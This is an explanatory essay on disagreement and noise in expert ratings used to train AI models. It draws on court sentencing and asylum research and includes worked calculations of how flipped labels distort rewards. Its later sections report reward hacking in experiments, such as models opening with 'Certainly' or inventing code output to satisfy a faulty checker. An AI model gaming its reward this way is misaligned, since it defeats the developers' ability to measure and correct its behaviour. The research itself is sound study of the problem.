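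An AI developer faces this problem whenever a rubric has to cover a situation its writers did not foresee. A criterion such as "recommends seeing a doctor" is easy to apply consistently, but it gives the same credit to a useful recommendation and to one made to a user who has just explained that the nearest doctor is two days away.

#### Errors that everyone shares

For many years federal law treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Critics considered this ratio far too harsh on crack offenders, and in 2010 Congress reduced it to 18 to 1. The ratio created no disagreement between judges, because all of them had to apply it. Anderson and his co-authors explicitly exclude it from their definition of disparity, which covers only differences that depend on which judge decides the case. Under that definition, even a very bad rule creates no disparity if every judge applies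 it the same way.

Loosening such a rule could reduce the total error. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 50 months and the rule makes four judges all give 60. There is no noise, but the bias is 10, so the mean squared error is 100. If the judges choose freely and give 44, 50, 56 and 62 months, noise² rises to 45. Their average is 53, so bias² falls to 9, and the mean squared error is 54.

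Some observers think something like this happened after *Booker*. Law360 quotes a commentator who attributes most of the growing disparity to judges who wanted to give more lenient sentences than the overly severe Guidelines called for. The Commission's data fit this view. In Chicago, for example, the average sentence fell from 10.1% below the bottom of the Guidelines range to 28.1% below it. But the data can't establish that the lower sentences were better.

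### Rubrics and published principles for AI

The court evidence suggests that a detailed rubric will reduce differences in graders' overall strictness more than differences in how they react to particular answers. Expert graders with written criteria agreed moderately in *PRBench* and closely in *MoReBench*, but three psychiatrists who shared a rubric and trained together still agreed poorly. The studies had different experts judging different material, and no group graded the same answers without criteria, so this direct evidence can't show how much the criteria helped.

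A more direct test concerns the general principles that AI companies write for their models, such as "avoid harm" or "respect the user's autonomy". *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by He, Nadeem and colleagues, applies two legal remedies for ambiguity to such principles. Legislatures can amend an unclear law, and courts can adopt conventions for reading it. The researchers tried a version of each on 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. They rewrote principles that a panel of language models had interpreted in different ways and, separately, gave the panel instructions for interpreting the principles without changing them. Both methods made the panel's verdicts more consistent.

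This supports rewriting unclear criteria, but language models may respond to clearer wording more readily than ethicists, who can understand a sentence and still reject it. Another limitation is that the test measured consistency, which a rewritten principle could produce by settling a hard question the wrong way, as the crack ratio did.

#### Rules for models and rules for raters

OpenAI has recently moved from detailed rules towards judgment in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) organises the document around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, and removes much of the detailed guidance on style. The company reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. It has kept firm boundaries on the models' behaviour.

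Giving a model more freedom looks similar to what *Booker* did for judges, but it may affect noise differently. Each defendant gets one of several hundred judges, who vary in strictness, whereas users of the same model largely face the same general strictness. The extra freedom therefore doesn't create the differences between judges that the Commission measured, although the model may still treat similar requests inconsistently.

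Raters, much like judges, have to interpret broad standards. If a company asks fifty experts whether an answer shows "care", each expert has to decide what care requires, and the data will include both strict and lenient readings. A developer can publish broad values for a model and still give raters narrower questions, but it then has to check that those questions capture what the values are supposed to mean.

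#### Worked precedents

A developer can give raters a collection of decided cases instead of more rules, similar to the precedents courts use. Each entry would contain an answer, its score, the reason for the score and, most usefully, a change that would have led to a different score. For example, an entry might record that an answer about fasting got a 4 because the user was a healthy adult, and that it would have got a 2 if the user had mentioned an eating disorder. Raters can see from this entry which fact mattered, which they could not see from the answer and score alone.

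Raters who use precedents may match a new case to an old one by topic and overlook the fact that decided the old one. An early mistake may also spread to every later case that resembles it. A developer can reduce this second risk by letting raters challenge a precedent and by recording who decided it and when. A developer can easily test whether precedents help by having a random half of the raters use the rubric alone and the other half use the rubric and the precedents to rate the same answers.

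### Revising a rubric after an audit

A noise audit of a draft rubric should record each rater's decision on every criterion as well as the total score, because a disagreement over the total doesn't show which criterion caused it. The developer can then rank the criteria by how much noise they contribute, starting with those worth many points. The developer can also ask raters who disagreed to explain their decisions before they talk to each other.

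| What the explanations reveal | What to change |
|---|---|
| Raters read a word differently | Define it, or add a precedent on each side of the line |
| One criterion asks two questions | Split it and score the parts separately |
| Raters guessed a missing fact | Add the fact to the item, or allow "can't tell" |
| Raters agree on the facts but weigh them differently | Leave the wording alone and record the disagreement |

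The second row would have helped with a criterion such as "states its limits and refers the user to a professional". If an answer does only one of these, each rater has to decide which matters more. If the criterion is split into two yes-or-no questions, raters will probably agree on what the answer contains. Someone still has to decide how many points each part is worth, but they do so once, openly, and can change the points later without collecting the ratings again.

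The last row is there because better wording can't resolve a difference in values and can only hide the difference by making some experts record judgments they don't hold.

#### Comparing the old rubric with the new one

Testing the revised rubric on the items that prompted the revision will make it look better than it is. Those items had unusually high disagreement partly by chance, so disagreement would probably fall the second time even if the rubric hadn't changed. Raters may also improve with practice, just as sentencing disparity may already have been falling before the federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987.

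A better test uses new items and randomly assigns raters to the old or the new version of the rubric. Suppose ten raters use each version on the same 40 items. If the remaining noise follows a bell curve, the estimate of pattern noise² (including occasion noise) has a relative standard error of √(2/(9 × 39)), or about 7.5%, for each version. The difference between the versions has a standard error of about 11%, so the test can detect a reduction of a little over 20%. For level noise², the standard error is still 47% per version because it depends on the number of raters. A test of this size can show whether a rubric reduces disagreement about particular answers, but not whether it reduces differences in strictness.

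#### Checking what the agreement cost

A rubric whose only criterion is "includes a crisis number" would produce almost perfect agreement among raters, but it would also give a high score to a cruel answer that ended with a phone number. Three checks can catch less obvious versions of this problem.

A separate group of experts can score the same answers without any rubric. Each expert's scores will be noisy, but the average of ten or more is a reasonable guide to what experts as a group care about. If experts agree more under the new rubric but their scores move further from this average, the rubric has probably dropped something that matters. The average is an imperfect standard because it includes any bias the experts share.

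Second, the developer can write pairs of items that differ in one important fact. For example, a user asking about alcohol is fifteen in one version and thirty in the other, and the model's answer is the same in both. If experts without a rubric score the answer differently in the two versions, but the scores are the same when the rubric is used, the rubric needs a criterion for age. Pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the user's name, test whether the rubric produces different scores when they should be the same.

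Third, raters can be allowed to depart from the rubric, as judges can from the Guidelines. The rater records the score that the rubric produces and, if it seems wrong, adds a different score and a reason. The pattern of departures helps the developer find the problem. If most raters depart in the same direction by about the same amount, as the judges in Oklahoma City came to do, the rubric probably contains a shared error and needs a new weight or criterion. If some raters depart often and others hardly ever, as in Boston, changing a weight won't bring their scores closer together, and the developer has to find out whether they are making mistakes or applying different standards.

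## Telling error from principled disagreement

A developer who averages ratings assumes the differences between them are unwanted. A noise audit can't show whether this is true. Two ethicists may give the same answer a 2 and a 5 because one misread it, or because they disagree about when a lie is permissible. Averaging makes sense if the difference comes from chance mistakes, but if it comes from their moral views, the average is a score neither would defend. Legal scholars have long had a similar argument about how much it matters that judges disagree.

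### Why a defensible decision can still be unfair

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues quote Robert Jackson, a former US attorney general, who told Congress in 1940 that it was "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice" for a judgment to depend on the personality of the judge who happened to get the case. This objection applies even when every judge is reasonable.

Perry (2023), in *Consistency in Administrative Law*, discusses the English case of Jim Robinson and Vincent Hickey. Both were still in prison for murder 18 years after the killing, when it emerged that the police had fabricated the evidence. They had a right to compensation, minus a deduction for their other convictions. Robinson's assessor deducted 10% and Hickey's deducted 25%, although Hickey's record was no worse. Hickey appealed as far as the House of Lords and lost. The courts considered his deduction reasonable in itself,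 and held that an assessor doesn't have to follow a colleague's decision that he believes is wrong.

Perry thinks Hickey's assessor should have matched the earlier deduction unless he was more likely to be right than the earlier assessor. Suppose each assessor has the same chance, p, of reaching a correct figure. A correct decision is worth 1, and treating like cases alike adds a bonus, f, but only if the earlier decision was correct, since fairness gives no reason to repeat a mistake. Matching the earlier decision is then worth p(1 + f) on average, while departing from it is worth only p. The argument also works if more than one figure is correct. If 10% and 25% are both acceptable, fairness still favours giving Hickey the same 10% as Robinson.

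The common figure would still depend on chance. If Hickey's assessor had gone first, both men would have lost 25%. To avoid this, someone has to choose the standard deliberately before the cases arrive.

People who use an AI model may have a similar claim to equal treatment. Suppose one ethicist happens to rate the training examples about dementia and another rates those about terminal illness. The model could learn to recommend comforting lies in one setting and condemn them in the other, even though nobody could give a user a reason for the difference. This is a reason to set a common standard for the model's behaviour, but not for raters to copy each other.

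### Why some disagreement may be worth keeping

In *Learning to Live with Unequal Justice*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky asks whether the asylum system can become substantially more consistent without unacceptable drawbacks. *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2008) quotes his conclusion that people must sometimes "learn to live with unequal justice because the alternatives are worse". He feared, for example, that officials would fire adjudicators with unusual grant rates, which would make the others less independent. The recent firing of the New York judges who granted asylum most often resembles what he described, whatever the motive.

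Legomsky also thinks asylum adjudicators have an exceptionally wide range of choice. Taylor (2008), in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, explains that claims fall along a continuum but the adjudicator has to say yes or no, often on the applicant's word. Taylor adds that nobody may ever know whether the decision was accurate. Suppose claims are spread evenly in strength from 0 to 100. Two officers judge the strength of every claim identically, but one grants those above 40 and the other those above 60. They will reach opposite decisions on a fifth of the claims, even though they disagree only about how strong a claim must be.

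Taylor also describes an attempt to reduce such differences by managing the judges. In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration singled out judges who granted more than 70% of disability claims for extra review. At first, it reviewed only their decisions to grant benefits. The agency argued that high grant rates signalled error and that claimants already appealed many denials. An association of the judges sued. By the time the court ruled in 1984, the agency had stopped targeting individual judges, so the court let the programme continue. But it found that the focus on grant rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". A developer who rechecks only the most generous ratings would put similar pressure on raters.

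Another reason to accept disagreement is that rules which guarantee consistency have to ignore some morally relevant facts. A research ethics committee can follow a fixed procedure that leaves out many of these facts, or use discretion and accept that other committees will sometimes decide differently. *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?* (2019), which compares the committees' work with criminal sentencing, calls this "the decision-maker's dilemma" and favours discretion, with safeguards to improve consistency.

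*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* argues against treating inconsistency as proof that committees are incompetent or capricious. In their letters, the committees mentioned the interests of the wider community far less readily than informed consent, which suggests that some principles are more firmly part of their routines than others. If so, agreement about consent may partly reflect habit, and a committee that raises a less familiar concern may look inconsistent because it noticed something the others missed.

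*Uniformity and Integrity in Immigration Law* (2014), an essay on the opinions of Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, takes an intermediate position. It accepts that uniform decisions promote fairness and hold officials to account, but argues that courts can serve these values even when outcomes differ, by insisting on consistent legal standards and stated reasons. This is little comfort to an asylum seeker whom a strict judge turns down, however well the judge explains the denial. The approach suits expert rating better, because a dataset can hold two scores and the reasons for both, while a court has to impose one sentence on each defendant. The developer can therefore ask every rater the same question, with the same facts, and decide later what to do with the different scores.

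### The same dispute over AI ratings

Two studies from 2026 argue that AI developers discard legitimate disagreement when they settle on a single answer or label. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge AI answers to 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three people judged three answers to each question and could accept any number of them. For 79% of the questions, at least two answers each won a majority. Keeping only the most popular answer would therefore lose others that most people also accepted. Sometimes two answers are both right under different readings of the question. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

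The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, each answer would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of the questions would have had two or more such answers. The result shows that participants found most answers acceptable, but not that they shared coherent views about which ones. They had also been told in the instructions that there was no single correct answer.

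The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice. Two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, because it offered realistic options. Chua and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how common such reasons are.

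*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled hateful, offensive or normal by three crowdworkers. The workers disagreed about nearly half of the posts. In 42.6% of the disagreements in the test set, they split only between "hateful" and "offensive", which the researchers interpret as a difference in where people draw the line. In the other 57%, at least one worker labelled the post normal, so most of these disagreements were not only about the line between hateful and offensive.

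The workers had also highlighted the words that justified their labels. The overlap between two workers' highlights was about the same whether they chose different labels (0.586 on average, where 1 means identical words) or the same label (0.568). This is reasonable evidence against careless reading, because if misreading had caused the disagreements, workers who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. It doesn't establish that workers had settled standards, because a worker who highlights a slur may call it hateful one day and offensive the next.

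Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with only three raters per post, they can't tell differing standards from error, since a two-to-one split could mean that one rater misread the post. They suggest using larger panels and collecting information about raters' backgrounds. A larger panel would give a better estimate of the size of the minority, but only repeated ratings can show whether the same people would disagree with the majority again.

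### Four tests

#### Does the rater repeat the judgment?

Hidden repeats can help tell error from principled disagreement, but a single repeat proves little. Someone who picks scores at random on a five-point scale will land within one point of their earlier score 52% of the time. Testing a rater on a group of items that raise the same issue is better. For example, the group could include eight answers that recommend a comforting lie and eight similar answers that don't. If a rater rejects all of the first eight and accepts all of the others, chance is a very poor explanation, because someone flipping a coin would produce this pattern once in 65,536 attempts. The answers without a lie are necessary because a rater who is harsh about everything would also reject the eight lies.

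#### Does it follow from a stated standard?

Reasons that raters give after scoring may be rationalisations. The same doubt applies to the judges' sentencing goals and the psychiatrists' three outlooks. Raters should therefore write down their standard before scoring. A colleague who has read the standard but not seen the scores then tries to predict how the rater will score new items. If these predictions are no more accurate than using the panel's average score, the standard probably doesn't determine the rater's scores.

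#### Does it persist after facts are shared?

Raters may agree about what matters and still give different scores because they imagine different users or know different medical facts. The developer can collect the facts that raters mention, check them, send everyone the same summary and ask for new scores. The summary should leave out colleagues' scores, which could anchor the new ones.

#### Does it survive rewording?

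A developer can test a rater by rewording an answer without changing what it recommends. A large change in the score suggests that the rater was reacting to the wording. Experts can fail this test, as philosophers did when their choice between programmes depended on whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or as deaths.

### Testing one disputed answer

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what to say to her father, who has dementia and keeps asking when his wife, who died two years ago, will be home. The chatbot suggests telling him that his wife is out and then asking him how they met. Five ethicists rate this advice from 1 to 5. They rate it again a month later, then after reading a summary of the father's condition, and finally in a version that says "lie and tell him that she is out".

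| Rater | First score | A month later | After the summary | With the word "lie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

C had assumed that the father was only a little forgetful and would soon discover the deception. According to the summary, he forgets the news every time and grieves as if hearing it for the first time. C's low score was stable, but it depended on a mistaken assumption.

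D's scores vary even when nothing relevant has changed. E accepts the advice until someone calls it a lie. E may simply dislike the word, or may not have noticed until then that the advice involved lying, so it is worth asking E which is true.

A and B pass all four tests if their scores also match their written standards. A's standard is that nobody should deceive a person who hasn't agreed to it. B's is that deception is acceptable when the truth would cause suffering and do no good. A colleague correctly predicts from these standards that A will mark down an answer about hiding medicine in food and that B will first want to know what the medicine is for.

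The first scores average 3.6 and seem to show a panel divided three to two. The tests show that one rater firmly objects, B approves, C approves once informed, and the views of D and E are unclear. The developer should use C's informed score and treat D's and E's scores as uncertain, but has no reason to dismiss any of the raters. A rater who is torn over this answer may have firm views on other answers.

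Testing this one answer took 20 ratings instead of five, so a developer can test only a sample, preferably of issues that come up often or could cause serious harm.

### Why stability is not enough

The tests can show that a judgment comes from a standard, but not that the standard is a good one, so a prejudiced rater can pass all of them. Such a rater might consistently mark down answers that treat a same-sex couple as a family, state that rule openly, know all the facts, and give the same rating when the wording changes. The asylum officer who rejected all 273 Chinese claims he or she decided was also perfectly consistent.

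A failed test doesn't prove that a view is unreasonable either. Perry points out that it isn't irrational to hold contradictory beliefs at different times, because people change their minds. D may have thought harder about the father's situation during the month. Asking raters to explain large changes helps show whether they reconsidered or were careless.

Deciding whether a stable standard is defensible requires examining the reasons for it. The standard should not depend on a claim known to be false, and the rater should be willing to apply it to people they like as well as people they don't. It also helps to ask whether the rater could justify the standard to the people it affects. Rater A could explain to the father's family why honesty matters even in this case, and they might disagree without thinking A unreasonable. These checks rule out some standards, but reasonable people can disagree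 about how to apply them, so whoever makes the decision should sign it and record their reasons.

### What to do with disagreement that passes

#### Predict the spread of ratings

Instead of predicting one correct verdict, a model can predict how many raters would choose each one. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to do this for pairs of answers. In one version, the model sees a single vote on each pair. It states the probability, p, that a rater will prefer answer 2 and earns a reward of

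1 − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 if the rater preferred answer 2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer 2. A model that says 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while one that says 1 earns only 0.70. The model therefore does best by reporting the actual split, even though it never sees two votes on the same pair.

Li and colleagues also found that 50,000 pairs with one vote each led to better predictions than 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, although they trained the models differently in the two cases. However, the votes came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played randomly chosen personas, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn how opinions vary among ethicists.

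A predicted split reflects raters' mistakes as well as their principles, and it doesn't determine what the model should do. A prediction of 50% could mean that half the raters feel strongly each way or that all of them are guessing.

#### Model raters or groups separately

A developer can also train a model to predict each rater's verdict. Muhumuza and colleagues tried this with 106 HateXplain workers and averaged the predictions. The resulting model correctly classified 83% of the posts on which the workers agreed and 55% of those on which they disagreed. A model trained on majority labels scored 80% and 58%. The researchers conclude that modelling individual raters does not solve the problem.

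This may be too harsh, because they judged both models against one label per post, which is an odd test for a method meant to preserve several labels. Even a randomly chosen worker from the three would match a two-to-one majority only 67% of the time. Modelling raters separately did make the model less overconfident. When it wrongly classified a post that had split the workers between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence was 50%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels.

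The main drawback of modelling individuals is the amount of data it requires. Muhumuza and colleagues needed at least 50 posts per worker, and ethicists' time is much more expensive than workers' time. Averaging the individual predictions can also hide the minority again. Modelling groups needs less data per person, but it assumes that members of a group think alike. If the developer then gives each user the answers their group prefers, the developer has to know or guess the user's group, and may end up telling people what they already believe.

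#### Choose the panel's composition openly

If A's and B's standards are both defensible, the outcome of a majority vote depends on how many people of each kind the developer hired. A panel with five members who think like A and four who think like B will reject every comforting lie. Replacing one member could reverse all these decisions. The developer should therefore decide the panel's composition in advance, publish it and explain it. Gordon and colleagues proposed a related method, jury learning, in 2022. It models every rater and lets the developer set the weight of each demographic group afterwards, so the developer can see how much the results depend on those weights.

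The drawback is that someone has to defend the proportions, and no choice is neutral. Matching the general population gives little weight to the people most affected, and matching the profession gives them none unless they belong to it. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that people from the communities targeted by hateful posts help label those posts. They also warn that repeatedly reading such posts can harm these raters, who would need fair pay, clear warnings and mental health support. For the question about dementia, a developer might include family carers, some of whom would find the work distressing for similar reasons.

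#### Refer the question to whoever sets the model's principles

Some disagreements between raters are about policy. For example, the people responsible for a model's principles, not individual raters, should decide whether it may recommend deceiving a person with dementia. The rating team can send them the disputed answer, both standards, and the best argument for each. Once they decide, raters can answer a narrower question, such as whether an answer follows the policy. The raters' original scores should stay in the dataset so that the decision can be reviewed later.

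Referral is slow, and a bad decision biases every rating. Referral also concentrates power. A company has the authority to decide how its model behaves, but that gives it no special insight into whether a lie is wrong. Asking outside experts or the people affected before each decision reduces this risk but takes even longer.

Those responsible may also decide that the model shouldn't take a side. It could tell the daughter that some families avoid lying and steer the conversation towards happy memories, while others say that her mother is out, and it could explain the reasons for each approach. A and B might both accept this answer. But the daughter wanted to know what to say when her father next asks where his wife is, and she would still have to choose.

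## What noisy ratings do to a trained model

Some ratings will still be wrong after a developer has clarified the rubric and referred policy questions to the people responsible for them. Their harm depends on whether the errors are random or correlate with a feature of the answers that the model can learn to produce.

### Random flips shrink the reward

Statisticians call the formula that links raters' choices to rewards the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the chance that a rater prefers answer 1, a developer can work backwards from it to the gap between the two rewards:

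reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If careful raters would prefer answer 1 90% of the time, the gap is ln 9, or 2.20.

Now suppose raters pick the wrong answer by mistake with probability e, whatever the answers contain. Answer 1 wins when a rater prefers it and makes no mistake, or prefers answer 2 and makes one:

observed share = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With p = 0.9 and a flip rate of e = 0.2, answer 1 wins 74% of comparisons and the reward gap falls to 1.05. The reward model still scores the better answer higher, as it will for any flip rate below 50%.

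However, flips shrink large gaps more than small ones:

| Careful raters who prefer answer 1 | True gap | Gap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

If 20% of ratings are flipped, no answer can beat another more than 80% of the time, so the reward gap between them can't exceed 1.39 in log-odds. An answer that encourages suicide may therefore score only slightly lower than one that is merely unhelpful.

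A flip rate of 20% is plausible for experts. If each of *ClinAlign*'s three physicians had flipped labels at random with probability e, all three would have agreed on 1 − 3e(1 − e) of the pairs. They agreed on 55.2%, which implies a flip rate of about 18%. The real rate was probably lower, because some of the disagreement must have come from close calls or different standards.

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a training method that subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels, and puts most real noise rates between 5% and 20%. For a single pair with an observed preference of 74% and a flip rate of 20%, the correction is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6, which recovers the original 90%. But if the developer assumes a flip rate of 25%, the correction overshoots, giving a preference of 98% and a gap of 3.89 instead of the true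 2.20.

Repeating some comparisons without telling the rater helps to estimate how often raters flip their choices by mistake. A rater who has a firm preference but flips it with probability e will contradict the earlier choice on a fraction 2e(1 − e) of repeats, so contradictions on 32% of repeats suggest a flip rate of 20%.

### Errors that depend on the content

Real raters' mistakes are rarely spread evenly. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers raters who err more often when two options look similar or when an important detail is hard to notice. For example, a rater may miss a dangerous drug dose in a fluent answer.

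Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer a curt but correct answer to a fluent one with the wrong dose, but the fluency misleads raters so often that the flip rate is 70%. The correct answer then wins only 34% of the time, and the reward gap is −0.66, which favours the dangerous answer. Collecting more ratings only makes the developer more certain of the wrong preference, because the standard error falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons to half a point with 10,000.

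Uneven error rates can do harm even if raters still choose the better answer more often than the worse one. Suppose raters flip 40% of their choices on suicide and 10% on everything else. A true gap of 2.20 shrinks to 0.32 on suicide and 1.52 elsewhere. In the standard method, ideal training multiplies the model's odds of giving the better answer over the worse one by exp(gap/β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If β is 1, the odds are multiplied by 9 with accurate ratings, 4.6 with 10% flips, and 1.4 with 40% flips. Training would therefore improve the model least on suicide, which was also one of the topics the three psychiatrists disagreed on most.

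Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to estimate a separate flip rate for each pair of answers. Their method uses the answers' length, how predictable the text is to the model, and how strongly the model already favours one answer. If the estimated rate exceeds 50%, the method can train the model towards the answer the rater rejected.

This method may work well for slips, since Xu and colleagues assume that noise usually comes from outside influences such as distraction. It is riskier for ethical ratings, because an ethicist with an unusual but consistent standard may look like someone who keeps making mistakes. The method could then reverse that ethicist's votes.

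Estimates of noise in existing datasets have a similar weakness, because they measure disagreement with a particular statistical model, which isn't the same as error. That is why two estimates for HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of comparisons, differ. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 38.97% of its human choices as possibly wrong, while in *RLTHF* (2025) a model disagreed with 25% of them. Reversing that 25% before training produced a better model, so many of those choices were probably mistakes by the standard of that test.

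### Learning from one rating per item

Independent errors can average out even if each pair of answers has only one rating, because a reward model combines evidence across pairs. To learn how a feature of an answer, such as a referral to a doctor, affects raters' choices, it uses every pair in which that feature appears.

Suppose careful raters would prefer the answer with a referral 70% of the time. In 1,000 pairs with one rating each and 20% of the ratings flipped, that answer wins about 62% of the time. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so the ratings still give the reward model strong evidence that referrals are better.

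This fails if one rater dominates a topic. Level noise cancels when the same person compares both answers, but a personal dislike of comforting lies does not. If ten raters each judge 100 of the 1,000 pairs on dementia, their leanings partly offset each other. If one judges 910 pairs and the other nine judge ten each, the effective number of raters is

1 / (sum of squared shares) = 1 / (0.91² + 9 × 0.01²) ≈ 1.2.

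The dataset is just as large, but the reward model learns mostly one person's view. A developer can calculate this number for every topic before training.

Adding raters doesn't remove a bias they share, so if most experts rate long answers too highly, the reward model will learn to reward length. A reward model may also memorise individual mistakes, especially if it trains on the same ratings many times.

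### Choosing the top score also selects errors

Training favours answers with high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because it was overrated. Suppose a model writes ten answers whose true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the ratings are perfect, the top-rated answer has an expected quality of 1.54.

If each rating also includes an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the top score averages about 2.18. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that score on average, and the top-rated answer's expected quality is only 1.09.

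Choosing from more answers still helps in this example. The best-rated of 100 answers has an expected quality of 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the ratings had no error.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the ratings are accurate except on 1% of answers, which are three points worse than average but are rated five points above average. A batch of ten usually contains none of these, and the expected quality of its top-rated answer is about 1.1 points above average. A batch of 500 nearly always contains at least one, so the expected quality falls to about three points below average, much worse than choosing at random.

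Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection. It makes high-scoring answers more likely, then samples and scores new answers from the updated model, so a rare flaw that gets a high score becomes more common. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Python code. Instead of running tests on the code, they had a smaller model judge whether it would pass. The predicted score kept rising, but the true score on new problems peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%. With a larger model as the judge, the final score was 86.9%, close to the 88.4% achieved with real tests. Each judge was used in only one training run.

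### Experiments that add noise

#### Noise in preference labels

Researchers can test the effect of noise most directly by corrupting the comparisons used to train a model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), cited by Xu and colleagues, found that a 10% increase in flipped preferences can cause a 30% drop in how often the trained model's answers win comparisons.

A model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices may not reveal the harm done by noisy ratings. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), added noise slightly improved one method's accuracy on new pairs, but the trained model's answers won fewer comparisons.

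#### Random errors in the reward

Most recent experiments use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on Python problems while randomly accepting some wrong programs and rejecting some correct ones. Their theory predicts that the direction of learning depends on

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected.

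When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which random flips shrink a preference. The model solved 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows how many it solved afterwards, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
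| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

Rad and colleagues argue that random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is positive. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and their analysis shows that the end point changes if training penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as RLHF usually does.

At the same J, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to choose a grader. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with similar accuracy at checking citations differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones.

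Plesner and colleagues tested a milder form of noise, in which all the rewards for a question were sometimes reversed together. Reversing the rewards for up to 20% of questions lowered the average score by less than one point, although a loss of more than four points is also consistent with the data. Reversing rewards for individual answers at the same rate lowered scores more. With 10% noise, the final score was 88.3% when rewards were reversed by question and 86.3% when they were reversed by answer, but the second figure comes from only two runs.

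Tolerance for noise also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

#### Wrong labels that stay wrong

Wrong labels in a dataset usually don't change during training, so a model gets the same wrong label every time it trains on that item. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, simulated this with wrong mathematical answers that the model itself had produced. They found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers in a dataset from earlier research were right, which had made training on noise look less harmful. After they removed these, accuracy fell by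 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%.

Zhu and Kang also studied real human errors in a dataset used to train models to turn questions into database queries. They checked 600 examples and corrected 62% of them. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. A method designed to compensate for random errors did not reliably help. It also failed on the mathematics data, even when the researchers gave it the true error rate.

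#### Errors the model can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared to 85.6% with a correct checker.

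The initial error rate did not predict the damage to the model. Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted answers close to the right number. Accepting only answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, produced fewer errors at first than accepting both, but led to worse models. The damage depended more on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour went with correct answers.

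Persistent errors aren't always exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) examined faulty tests that came with a real programming dataset. It reports that the faulty tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and that the errors did not become more common during training.

Rubric-based medical training is closer to expert ethical feedback. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak language model graded answers against medical rubrics. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. This trend did not appear with a stronger grader, but judges who didn't use the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so better grading evidently could not make up for what the rubric left out.

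### Why ethical ratings may be less forgiving

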